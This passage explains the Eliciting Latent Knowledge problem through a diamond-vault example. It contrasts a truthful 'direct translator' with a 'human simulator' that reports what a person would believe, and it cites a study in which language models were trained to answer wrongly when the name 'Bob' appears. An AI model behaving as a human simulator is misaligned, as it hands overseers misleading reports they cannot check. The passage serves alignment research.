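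The reporter might learn to do either of two things. A "direct translator" finds the part of the predictor's network that corresponds to the diamond and reports its value. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. Suppose that the person starts out 90 percent sure that the diamond is safe, and thinks the camera shows a diamond 99 percent of the time if it is there and 1 percent of the time if it isn't. After the person sees a diamond on the screen, Bayes' rule gives

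0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.999

If a thief has taken the diamond and taped a photograph over the camera lens, the human simulator still reports that the diamond is almost certainly there, while the direct translator reports that it is gone. People can supply training answers only for cases they understand, and both reporters give the same answers in those cases. Training therefore rewards them equally and may produce the human simulator if it is easier to learn.

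One could alter the predictor's internal state without altering the video, and see whether the reporter's answer changes. The human simulator's answer would not change, because it depends only on the video. Some entrants in a prize competition suggested rewarding reporters that respond to more than the video. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which a reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would depend on the internal state without describing it accurately. In the vault example, it would report that the diamond was missing about once in a thousand times, whether or not it was really there.

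A stricter test would check that the answer changes in the right way, but that requires knowing which internal state means that the diamond is gone, and finding that state was the original problem. The theorem about unrestricted translations points to the same difficulty, because a flexible enough reporter can match the predictor to almost any account of the vault.

The problem may be easier in practice than in the worst case. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained language models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could still usually recover the right answer from the middle layers. But the researchers knew the right answers and had created the errors, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe would work on questions that no person can check.
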